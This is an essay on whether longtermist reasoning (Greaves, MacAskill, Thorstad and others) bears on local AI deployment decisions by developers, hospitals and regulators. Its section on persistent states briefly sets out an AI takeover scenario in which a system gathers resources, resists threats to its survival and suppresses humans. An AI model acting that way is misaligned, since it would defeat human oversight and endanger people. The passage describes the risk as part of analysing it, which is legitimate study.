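# Longtermist reasoning and local decisions about deploying AI systems

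## Longtermism and the decisions at issue

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The word dates from October 2017, when the philosopher William MacAskill proposed it for a group of concerns previously known by clumsier names such as "x-risk reduction". Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) point out in *Essays on Longtermism* that calls for long-term thinking about climate change or poverty usually concern the coming decades, perhaps a century, whereas longtermists have thousands or even millions of years in mind.

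Many longtermists count advanced AI among the greatest risks to the long-term future. Someone who agrees with them might expect longtermism to help them decide whether to release a model or install one in a hospital. A deployment decision is a choice about whether, where, when, for whom and under what limits to use an AI system. Most deployment decisions are local, meaning that one actor with a limited remit chooses from a short list of options.

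### From longtermism to strong longtermism

MacAskill originally defined longtermism as the view that effects on the very long-run future are the most important determinant of the value of what we do. In *'Longtermism'*, MacAskill (2019) explains that he softened this definition because he guessed that most people would accept the long-run future as one important priority, while even supporters found the stronger claim unintuitive. In a 2021 edit he settled on "a key moral priority" and kept the name strong longtermism for the view that it is "the" key priority. Under the current definition, a hospital board can treat the long-run future as one key priority alongside patient safety and its budget. On the stronger view, it would use short-run effects mainly to choose among options whose long-run effects are already among the best.

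In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) sets out the three premises of the case in MacAskill's 2022 book: future people count, there could be very many of them, and we can make their lives go better. Plant objects that these premises do not show that helping future people is a key moral priority. Philosophers also count, there could be many of them, and we could improve their lives, yet nobody infers that helping them is a key moral priority.

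The argument for strong longtermism supplies the comparison with other priorities that would close this gap. It begins with the moral claim that suffering does not matter less just because it happens later. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) imagine a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. They think it clear that, if nothing else differs, one should save the two. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) concede that this assumption is close to essential, because the argument would fail if welfare lost even a modest fraction of its importance with each passing year. They then claim that the best attainable benefits to the far future are many times greater than the best attainable benefits to the near future. Help for philosophers would not pass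 that test. The comparison therefore has the right form to answer Plant's objection, but whether it succeeds depends on the numbers behind it.

Greaves and MacAskill call their main thesis axiological strong longtermism, "axiological" meaning that it concerns how good options are. It applies to "the most important decision situations facing agents today" and has two clauses:

- (i) An option can be near-best overall only if it is also near-best for the far future.
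- (ii) Any option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The far future begins about 100 years after the decision, and the near future is everything before that. "Near-best" means close to the largest benefit available. Both clauses concern the options' prospects at the time of choice, not their actual outcomes. If clause (i) holds, a decision-maker can shortlist options by their far-future effects alone. Under clause (ii), most of the value of the shortlisted options lies in the far future.

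Greaves and MacAskill deliberately restrict their thesis to the most important decision situations. They have in mind a society or an individual free to spend money on any cause, and a person choosing a career. They do not claim that the thesis holds for every choice, and Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view. MacAskill had noticed a related difficulty with looser wordings. Most of the value of our actions might lie in their long-run effects while most of the differences between them lie in the short run, and in that case we should study the short run. A hospital comparing two diagnostic tools could easily be in this position.

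Deontic strong longtermism is the separate thesis that, in the same situations, one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and that delivers much larger benefits there than in the near future. This does not follow from the axiological thesis, because on many moral views people may decline to do what is best. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a pond for a football. The passer-by may refuse even if wading in would have the best effects, but must wade in if the child is drowning. Greaves and MacAskill generalise the point: one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. A donor choosing between charities easily meets those conditions. It is less obvious that a hospital does, since the best option for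 the far future might involve breaching one of its duties to particular patients.

### Expected value and the size of the future

Longtermists compare near and far benefits using expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300 = £3.

The same arithmetic yields an expected number of future people, and large possible populations dominate that number even when they are improbable. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 0.01% credence in humanity filling the Milky Way would by itself add at least 10³² lives to the expected number. The number stays small only if one is certain that the future population will be small, and they regard such certainty as overconfident. They also see that an argument resting on tiny credences in space settlement would persuade few people,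 so they work with three estimates. The last column below gives their figure for how much good $100 of AI safety spending would do under each estimate.

| Estimate | Expected future beings | What it corresponds to | Equivalent lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | A floor for any reasonable estimate, in their view, once space settlement and conscious digital minds have some probability | 1 trillion |
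| Low | 10¹⁸ | For instance, a one-in-a-billion credence in settling the Solar System, and none in digital minds or wider settlement | 1 million |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | Ten billion lives per century on Earth for a million years, and nothing larger | 100 |

For that column, Greaves and MacAskill assume that there is at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of the cases in which it would otherwise occur. The spending then lowers the risk by one in 100,000. On the restricted estimate, which leaves out space and digital minds, this is worth a billion lives, or 100 lives per $100. Their benchmark for near-term good is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The AI figure is 4,000 times larger.

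The conclusion does not depend heavily on the population estimates, since it holds even if they are cut by ten orders of magnitude. The probability of catastrophe and the amount by which spending reduces it are less certain. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and they rely on expert judgment, which tended to put the probability of existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1–10%. They also show that the result would reverse with 10¹⁴ future beings, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe and a billion dollars removing only 0.001% of that chance. On those assumptions, $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call this combination unreasonable but accept that the matter is contentious. The calculation estimates the value of money given to safety work, and nobody has a comparable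 figure for a deployment decision such as a hospital's choice of software.

### Persistent states

Large numbers of future people matter to a choice only if it can be expected to affect them. Most effects fade, or become so hard to foresee that the possible good and bad ones cancel in the calculation, which is known as washing out. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this happens in some decisions, and use the idea of a persistent state to explain why it doesn't happen in others.

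Greaves and colleagues illustrate persistent states with a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls back and forth on the turf but stays in a hole once it drops in. A persistent state is a subset of the conditions the world could be in at a single moment, such that once the world enters that subset, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. An act today can have lasting expected effects if at least two such states differ significantly in value, the world is not yet in either but might settle into one in the foreseeable future, and the act changes the probability that it settles into the better one.

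Human extinction is the clearest example of this structure. Humanity would almost certainly not evolve again after going extinct, and its survival is also fairly persistent. If future lives are good on the whole, even a small reduction in the probability of extinction therefore has enormous expected value.

The other main example is control by a superintelligent AI, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Greaves and MacAskill describe two routes to it. In a takeover, an AI system pursuing its own aims gathers resources, resists threats to its survival, and eliminates or permanently suppresses human beings. In an entrenchment, an authoritarian government gets the technology first, uses it to dominate the world, and hands power to an AI successor that shares the ruler's goals. Software can copy itself and does not age, so either arrangement could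 last as long as civilisation does. These cases also extend the argument's appeal to people who see no value in bringing extra people into existence. A large population might exist either way, so they can still care which outcome occurs.

Both examples fall under existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides such risks into four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the technological capability open to it; flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches that capability, but in a dismal form that cannot be remedied; and subsequent ruination, in which good prospects are later lost forever. One need not be a longtermist to worry about these risks, because if catastrophe is likely enough this century, the interests of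 people now alive are sufficient reason to prevent it.

More recent work treats extinction as less of a special case. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years remaining. He gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if no one on Earth did. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who occupies the future, and its expected value might be, say, 75% lower than the simple calculation implies. These are one philosopher's guesses, but they show that the case for preventing AI takeover depends on an assumption about the quality of different futures. An AI civilisation would probably go on growing after humans lost control, so counting inhabitants is not enough to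 show that this outcome is worse.

MacAskill also describes how a dominant power could make its institutions last. It would train an AI system to enforce a constitution, give that system control of the police and army, store copies in several places, and consult the original to check that later versions had not drifted. He argues that no past regime had these tools, in reply to the observation that history has so far been in constant flux.

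### Three kinds of deployment decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually has options beyond yes or no, such as delaying it, restricting who can use it, adding safeguards, or withdrawing it later. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used several of these options in 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it first limited a model to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, then launched a public version in June, less than three months later. The public model, Fable 5, had safeguards against hacking infrastructure and against questions about sensitive biology. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this division for its next versions, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models,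 cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September. Anthropic also posted a notice suspending access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Executives usually make this decision under the authority of a board, which in an ordinary company answers to stockholders. OpenAI's business is instead a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. A nonprofit controls the company, alone appoints its directors and can remove them (Delaware News, 2025). A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a product (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Under a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors may consider only its mission on questions of safety and security and must disregard stockholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.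 The phrase "all of humanity" is open to interpretation, but directors who thought it included people who will live in a thousand years would have some room to act on that view.

An organisation that adopts a system has a narrower choice. In a hospital considering an AI tool that reads scans, for example, a clinical or purchasing committee typically decides, subject to the hospital's management. It can refuse the tool, run a trial in one department, use it as a second reader behind a radiologist, or let it clear some scans unaided. It can also set rules for overriding the tool and switching it off, but it cannot decide whether the underlying model exists or who else uses it. The hospital's duties are first to its patients, then to its staff and whoever pays for the care. A public agency that automates decisions on welfare claims is also an adopter and, as a public body, it also owes claimants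 a fair procedure.

When a public authority, such as a legislature, minister or specialist regulator, permits or forbids a use, it decides for everyone in its jurisdiction. Its other usual options are to license the use with conditions, allow a time-limited trial, or require more evidence before deciding. These authorities all act for the public, but a regulator can do so only within the powers and purposes set by statute. For example, a medical-device regulator whose statute concerns safety and effectiveness for patients may have no legal basis for refusing an AI system that reads scans because it might contribute to a catastrophe in the next century. A legislature has more freedom because it can change the statute, though only people alive now can vote for its members.

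Anyone in these positions who takes the long-run future seriously faces three questions. Does giving priority to the long run help with the choice at hand? How can they weigh effects on patients, customers or citizens in the next few years against effects that may last for millennia? If long-run reasoning doesn't settle the choice, what else could guide it?

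## Whether the argument for longtermism reaches ordinary deployment decisions

Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism needs only one available act whose far-future benefits greatly exceed the best that anyone could do in the near future. If such an act exists, they argue, the far future should dominate the choice. Their largest figures are for spending on AI safety, which they value at 100 lives per $100 even on their lowest population estimate.

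Anyone free to spend money on any cause can take that option, and a graduate can do the equivalent by training as an AI safety researcher instead of a development economist. Greaves and MacAskill hold that such choices are enough to establish strong longtermism, even if its two clauses fail in every other situation.

A hospital considering software to read scans can choose only whether and how to use it. To extend the argument for longtermism to this decision, a longtermist would have to show that the far-future effects of one of these options outweigh the effects on patients.

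### Swamping options

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, gives this condition an exact form. For each option *o*, let ΔS be the change in value in the near future, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing, and let ΔL be the change in the far future. With E standing for expected value, *o* is a swamping option if

E[ΔL of *o*] > the largest |E[ΔS]| of any available option.

The vertical bars mean that the size of the short-run effect counts, whether it is good or bad. If the hospital's best tool would save ten lives and no other option has a larger short-run effect, a swamping option must have an expected long-run benefit of more than ten lives. Thorstad challenges the claim that the best option overall is a swamping option and is also near-best for the far future. "Near-best" might mean having at least 90% of the largest long-run benefit available.

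He sets aside cases in which the best option for the near future is also near-best for the far future. In such cases, longtermism could be true of a hospital's decision without changing it. The definition also misses some close choices. If one tool saves ten lives and another saves nine, a long-run advantage worth two lives would make the second tool better, although neither is a swamping option.

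Thorstad accepts that swamping options exist, and gives the example of the Spaceguard Survey, a set of projects funded by the US Congress that mapped about 95% of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre for $70 million. He puts its cost at about $7 per expected future life if the future holds 10¹³ lives. But he also states that one such asteroid hits Earth every 6,000 centuries and that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Those inputs give about $42,000 per life, which is worse than bednets. With 10¹⁸ future lives, the cost falls to 42 cents, so the survey would compare well with charities that save a life for several thousand dollars even if advance warning helped only occasionally.

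The survey had three advantages. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it has lasting effects. Astronomers have good evidence about how often asteroids strike and can predict their orbits far ahead. Congress also knew of a feasible programme it could fund. Thorstad argues that most decisions lack one or more of these advantages.

### Rapid diminution

For some options, the probability of a long-run effect falls faster than the size of the effect grows, which Thorstad calls rapid diminution. Suppose an act's possible long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The probability of saving more than fifty lives is then below one in a million, and astronomically large effects are so improbable that they add almost nothing to the expected value.

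Thorstad's evidence that many options have little lasting effect comes from persistence studies, which look for long-term effects of historical events. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least affected areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. If destruction on that scale can have so little lasting effect, a hospital's choice of software seems unlikely to have more.

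Some studies report lasting effects. For example, the plough may have increased the division of labour between men and women, and the African slave trade may have reduced trust and incomes in the hardest-hit regions. Thorstad replies that such findings are rare and often contested, and that most of these events also had comparably important short-run effects.

This evidence is a good guide to what usually happens over several decades, but it cannot rule out very small chances of enormous effects. If fifty historical events each had a 1% chance of changing the distant future, most likely none of them would have changed it, and longtermist calculations can depend on probabilities billions of times smaller. Using a bell curve rules out such chances only by assuming thin tails, and Thorstad does not claim that a bell curve is always the right model. He grants that some actions have a real chance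 of changing the future permanently, which is why his argument also relies on washing out.

### Washing out and the shrinkage factor

When large good and bad effects are about equally likely, they largely cancel in the expected value. For example, a driver might crash into the future founder of a world government or, just as easily, into the founder's chief opponent. Thorstad gives two reasons to expect such cancellation.

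One reason is the lack of evidence about distant effects. On a popular view of probability, someone who knows nothing about an option's long-run value should treat gains and losses of each size as equally likely. Weak evidence should then shift the balance only slightly. (Other philosophers think that ignorance of this depth leaves us clueless about which option is better, which is a different problem from cancelling.)

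The other reason is that long-range forecasts are unreliable. The few studies of forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead show mixed accuracy, and Thorstad knows of none that tests forecasts over centuries outside narrow scientific fields. Very few economists or risk analysts are willing to make such forecasts. Value is also harder to predict than any single quantity. A charity can estimate how many malaria deaths its bednets will prevent, but the nets also affect population, economic growth and government services.

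To show how unreliability should change an estimate, Thorstad borrows a model from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. An analyst starts with a bell curve for an option's long-run value, centred on zero. The variance of this curve, the prior variance, measures how large the analyst thinks long-run effects tend to be. The analyst then receives a forecast equal to the true value plus a random error, whose variance is the noise variance. The best estimate is the forecast multiplied by

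D = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance).

D is always between 0 and 1, so it shrinks the forecast towards zero. The table applies D to a forecast that a hospital tool will do long-run good equivalent to saving 1,000 lives.

| Noise variance divided by prior variance | D | Adjusted estimate (lives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

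If the tool also saves ten patients, the long-run effect stops outweighing the short-run one when the noise variance reaches 99 times the prior variance.

The formula's result depends on the analyst's prior, so it does not show that long-run effects are always negligible. If a forecast is a billion lives and its error has a standard deviation of a billion, a prior with a standard deviation of ten lives gives an adjusted estimate of about one ten-millionth of a life. A prior with a standard deviation of a million lives gives about 1,000 lives. Analysts with these two priors disagree about how often ordinary choices have huge consequences, and they cannot use the formula to determine who is right.

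Greaves and Tarsney suggest a reason to side with the first analyst. They propose starting from a fairly confident belief that any given choice barely changes the probabilities of humanity's long-term outcomes, then updating very little on ambiguous evidence. They also concede MacAskill's point that the probabilities needed to dismiss a speculative long-run project are just as subjective as those used to support it.

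### Option unawareness

Strong longtermism requires only one swamping option, so it is more likely to be true when there are many options. If each option had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being swamping, a list of four would have about a 0.4% chance of containing one, while a list of a million would contain about a thousand on average.

Thorstad argues that the list should include only options the decision-maker is aware of. Someone cornered in an alley by attackers does not act wrongly by failing to break open a steam pipe if the idea has never occurred to them. Excluding such options shortens the list and so lowers the chance that it contains a swamping option.

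Thorstad applies the point to an argument from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead suggested that the long-run benefits of preventing childhood blindness, such as faster national development, may far outweigh the benefit to the children themselves. Thorstad thinks this is false for most individual children, since one person rarely changes the distant future and might change it for the worse. He allows that there could be seventeen children somewhere whose treatment on particular days would improve the course of history. But a donor with $5,000 does not know who they are, and in practice chooses among about half a dozen charities.

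A hospital committee is in a similar position. Perhaps introducing a scan reader in a certain ward in a certain month would greatly improve the far future, but nobody on the committee could identify the ward or the month. Greaves and MacAskill recommend paying for research that might uncover better options. That advice suits a philanthropist, but a hospital has no budget for research into its effects on later millennia. Thorstad also means a deeper kind of unawareness, which a few hours of reading could not remove.

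### Replies to Thorstad

Mathers (2025) posted *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. The economist Philip Trammell replied that Greaves and MacAskill had already rebutted *The scope of longtermism* before Thorstad wrote it. Anyone deciding where to give a dollar can give it to an organisation that tracks asteroids, and Trammell argues that this does more than twice as much good in the long run as the best near-term charity does in the short run. The argument doesn't depend on whether the effects of most other acts fade or cancel out.

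The answer depends on how many people will live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that finding the remaining asteroids wider than ten kilometres would cost at most $1.2 billion. If the future holds 10¹⁸ people, each $100 spent on this would save 0.3 lives, twelve times as many as $100 spent on bednets. With 10¹⁴ people, it would save only 0.00003 lives, far fewer than bednets would.

Others in the thread that Mathers began raised a different worry. Karthik Tadepalli objected to using the example of asteroids to defend what longtermists do, because they mostly prioritize AI, where the evidence is much weaker. Trammell replied that he was defending only a claim about the range of decisions in which long-run effects dominate. His reply holds for donors, given the larger population estimates, but it does not extend to the hospital, because his reasoning always starts with a dollar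 that could be spent anywhere.

Trammell also questions the example of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He is right that a city can regain its pre-war population and still remain permanently several years behind where it would have been without the bombing. The comparisons between heavily and lightly bombed areas are better evidence for Thorstad, because a permanent delay should show up as a difference between them.

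The thread was originally about a related argument of Thorstad's, that longtermists overestimate the number of future people because surviving one extinction risk leaves humanity exposed to the others. If the total risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity could expect to last only about five more centuries. At ten billion lives per century, that is 5 × 10¹⁰ future lives, 2,000 times fewer than the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a very large future population is not extremely unlikely, because some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no group clearly opposes it. Even a modest chance of that outcome would greatly increase the expected number of future lives.

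### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Some longtermists think the far future is the most important consideration in many more decisions than those of donors and graduates. Greaves and Tarsney call this expansive longtermism and contrast it with the minimal form they think the standard argument supports.

| Question | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| What improves the far future? | Possibly only direct work on existential risks from technology | A very wide variety of actions |
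| Whose decisions does it cover? | Philanthropists, people choosing careers, and policymakers who allocate funds or regulate a few areas such as AI and biotechnology | Nearly everyone's, in nearly all situations |
| How long does it remain true as spending grows? | Possibly only until the work receives about 2% of world output | For decades, even if the far future receives more than half of world output |

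They offer two arguments for extending longtermism to everyday decisions. One is that these decisions can change how much money goes to longtermist causes. If a woman gives half of whatever is left in her bank account each month to preventing engineered pandemics, every purchase she makes slightly changes the funding for that work. Policymakers who affect the economy likewise affect how much everyone who donates can give.

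The other, the "many levers" argument, is that economic growth, education, population and norms of tolerance probably also make some difference to the long-run future, and almost every choice affects at least one of them. For instance, a nutritious breakfast might make someone more productive at work and so raise economic growth by a tiny amount. If 10³⁰ lives are at stake, even that effect could matter more than how the breakfast tastes.

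Greaves and Tarsney find these arguments suggestive but inconclusive. If reducing existential risk is only ten or a hundred times more valuable than the best near-term spending, faint indirect effects on it may count for less than direct effects on people now. They may count for at least as much if the ratio is ten billion to one. Reasonable people could accept either view of the ratio. The same uncertainty affects how much society should spend on reducing existential risk. In a simple model with diminishing returns, a ratio of 10 to 1 implies spending less than 1% of world output, while 10,000 to 1 implies about 71%.

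*Everyday longtermism* (Cotton-Barratt, 2021) proposes a way to act on long-run concerns without calculating such ratios. People would pursue proxy goals, nearer aims that tend to go along with a better far future, even when choosing what to talk about at dinner. One example is a primary school teacher who helps children to see themselves as moral actors and rewards clear thinking. Cotton-Barratt explains that the proposal requires only that the indirect effects of our actions after 50 years or more matter more, in expectation, than the effects we can observe directly, and does not require an astronomically large future.

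He does not claim that such acts are the best people can do. By his very rough estimate, the teacher's efforts would match the value of donating only once longtermist causes were already receiving $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. A hospital could still adopt a proxy goal, such as keeping its doctors able to notice and correct an AI system's mistakes. This would also benefit patients, so the hospital has reason to do it whether or not longtermism is true. The long-run argument would make a difference only if pursuing the proxy meant sacrificing some of patients' interests, and the committee would then need evidence that the proxy tracks the value of the far future.

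### A hospital tool that saves ten lives

Suppose a diagnostic tool would save ten patients while in use, and adopting it would also change the probability of human extinction by a tiny amount, *p*. If the future will contain *N* lives if humanity survives, all worth living, the expected long-run effect is *p* × *N* lives. This exceeds the short-run benefit when *p* is greater than 10/*N*.

The break-even change in risk is 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion, on the estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, and 10⁻²³ on the estimate of 10²⁴. A reduction in risk larger than the threshold would outweigh the benefit to patients, while an increase larger than the threshold would make adopting the tool do more harm than good, despite the ten lives saved.

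No experiment could detect changes this small. If the background risk of extinction this century were 0.1%, detecting a difference of 10⁻¹³ would take more than 10²³ histories with the tool and as many without it, and we can observe only one history. Expert judgment is also too imprecise. The estimates that Greaves and MacAskill cite for the probability of existential catastrophe from AI run from 1% to 10%, a range about 900 billion times as wide as that difference.

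The direction of the effect is equally uncertain. The tool might teach doctors to check AI output carefully, or it might make them used to accepting it. Its supplier might spend the revenue on safety testing or on building more powerful systems.

A longtermist could answer that expected value requires a best guess, not a measurement. The committee would then have to judge whether the reasons to expect less risk outweigh the reasons to expect more, by as little as one part in ten trillion. Even a very slight lean either way would outweigh the benefit to the ten patients, which would settle the decision only if the committee thought the reasons exactly balanced. The committee therefore has no reliable way to rank its options by their long-run effects. The calculation does not prove that those effects are unimportant, because nobody can show that the true effect is below the threshold either.

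The committee could reach the threshold much more easily by giving money away. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $10 for AI safety lowers existential risk by 10⁻¹³, which is worth ten lives on the lowest population estimate. But the committee has no authority to donate its budget for diagnostic software. Greaves and Tarsney make the same point about a transport minister who tries to divert money from an urban transport system to AI safety research. Higher authorities or the courts would stop the minister, so the donation is not a real alternative. Individual members of the committee can still give their own money, but that decision is separate from the choice of which scan reader to buy.

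### Where the argument has most force

Of the three kinds of deployment decision, the argument most plausibly applies to those made by public authorities, provided the authority is setting rules for the most capable AI systems. Minimal longtermism already covers policymakers who regulate AI. Their rules can bind every developer in a jurisdiction, so a company there cannot simply release what a rival has held back. A legislature can also fund safety research, an option missing from the hospital's list. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue more generally in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

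A company deciding whether to release one of the most capable models can move money and staff to safety research, and its choice could plausibly change existential risk by far more than a hospital's. Even on the lowest population estimate, a one-in-a-billion change in that risk would be equivalent to 100,000 lives. It is less clear that the company can tell which option lowers the risk.

Thorstad doubts that efforts to reduce risks from AI avoid his objections. The industry is hard to steer because it is large and well funded, and there is much less evidence about dangerous AI than about asteroids. Interventions can also backfire. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry more careful. Many longtermists later concluded that the company was not a strong advocate for safety, and the longtermists on its board lost their seats in the dispute of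 late 2023. The money may even have helped to build dangerous systems. Export controls on computer chips, which longtermists lobbied for, may also have backfired by worsening relations between the United States and China.

The argument is weakest for organisations that adopt AI systems for a limited purpose, such as the hospital or an agency that automates welfare claims. What the system can do also matters, whoever makes the decision. A medical regulator approving a scan reader, or a company releasing software that sorts invoices, has the same difficulty as the hospital in connecting its choice to the far future.

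## How one deployment could affect the long-run future

A simple AI system already in use could have effects that last for generations, for example if its biased decisions led to inequality that later governments could not undo. People who write about AI often divide its problems into near-term issues, such as biased software and accidents with self-driving cars, and long-term issues, such as the control of superintelligent systems. A scan reader would count as near-term under this division, which would make it seem reasonable for a hospital to leave the far future to others. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that the two labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI system is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme.

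Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh gave a reason to expect such effects in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019): technology is often path dependent, meaning that choices made now limit the choices available later. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Price quotes them in reply to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that regulators have to deal with both present and future risks, and the connections between them.

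These arguments show that a deployment today can affect the distant future. To conclude that a particular deployment will, a decision-maker needs to explain how it would cause a lasting change for better or worse. Longtermists and AI researchers have proposed that a deployment might make rivals hurry, set a precedent, prove impossible to reverse, add to a harm that many adopters cause together, or help society handle later dangers.

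### Competition between developers

When one developer releases a model, its rivals may release their own sooner. This affects the far future only if the rivals do less safety work in their hurry, and if that makes a permanent catastrophe more likely once far more capable systems arrive.

The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks. The New York Times reported in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (2023) that Google's chief executive had declared a "code red". It also reported that the company planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and had created a "green lane" to speed up its reviews of whether new AI technology was fair and ethical. This is good evidence that the launch made Google hurry, and some evidence that Google shortened its checks.

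Anthropic had made the opposite choice a few months earlier. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, as part of a general policy of trying not to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. If an early release would have set off the same rush, holding Claude back delayed the rush by little more than half a year, because OpenAI then launched ChatGPT.

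Even a short delay could be valuable on some estimates. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. On these figures, a launch that brought superintelligence forward by a week would raise the risk by about one in 5,000. McAleese acknowledges that both figures are very uncertain. Delay also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer, although natural ones such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add a risk of only about one in a million per year.

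It is much less clear that a single launch changes the date at all. OpenAI was already selling access to similar models, and Google had built chatbots that it had not released, so another company might well have launched a popular chatbot soon if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The launch may also have encouraged caution, not just haste, because it made people more worried about AI. The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park less than a year later, and by then existential risk had become a topic in the White House and Downing Street.

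This route is credible for the few developers whose rivals watch their releases closely. McAleese adds that the winner of a race may be a developer that neglected safety, since building a superintelligent system takes less work than building one that is also safe. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals could use the same point to justify releasing early and staying ahead. A hospital has no comparable influence on developers beyond the money it pays its supplier.

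### Precedent

A company that cannot slow its rivals may still influence how they release their models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but published only a version with 124 million. It feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes this process, which was meant to give people time to study each version and discuss its effects on society before the next one came out. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and hoped it would start a discussion of when AI researchers should hold back their work.

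The nine months produced some useful evidence. Researchers at Cornell found that readers rated text from the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version half its size, so the last stage made little difference. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But a developer can stage a release only while nobody else can build the same model, and two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

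Staged publication did not become the norm. OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and sold access to it from 2020. In 2022 the BigScience research project published BLOOM, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, for anyone to download. The broader practice of limiting access while studying misuse has lasted longer. Anthropic followed it in 2026, when it initially gave a new model to only a handful of organisations. It is hard to know how much GPT-2's release contributed to this practice, because companies that sell access to their models have a commercial reason to control them anyway.

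A precedent would affect the far future only if it lasted until AI systems were dangerous enough for it to matter, and if developers followed it even when they would lose a lot by doing so. The history of GPT-2 gives little reason to expect that a voluntary norm would meet these conditions.

Laws may have more lasting effects. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that small details of new laws and treaties could become very important later. For example, the Outer Space Treaty refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies". The other bodies in the solar system contain vastly more resources than the Moon, and it is still unclear which private uses of those resources would violate the treaty. Similarly, a legislature writing the first rules on what AI systems may decide, or on what rights they have, could settle much larger questions than it intends to. MacAskill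 cautions that he has not examined his proposals deeply and expects many of them to be misguided.

### Deployments that are hard to reverse

Unlike a precedent, which people can later abandon, a deployment is sometimes irreversible. OpenAI could not recall GPT-2 after publishing its weights, or trained parameters, because anyone could copy and run them. But it can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers.

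An organisation may also come to depend on a system that it could in principle switch off. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, explains that such lock-in often results less from technical superiority than from sunk costs, established routines, the need to coordinate with others, and even minor accidents. His example is the width of railway tracks. Britain settled its "gauge war" by an Act of Parliament in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped to make one of them standard. Jedlička expects early choices about AI systems, such as their training data and which instructions they should prioritise, to have similarly lasting effects on their successors.

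The railway example also shows why lock-in alone doesn't make a decision important to a longtermist. The choice of gauge has lasted well over a century, but the world would probably be about as good if engineers had chosen a different one.

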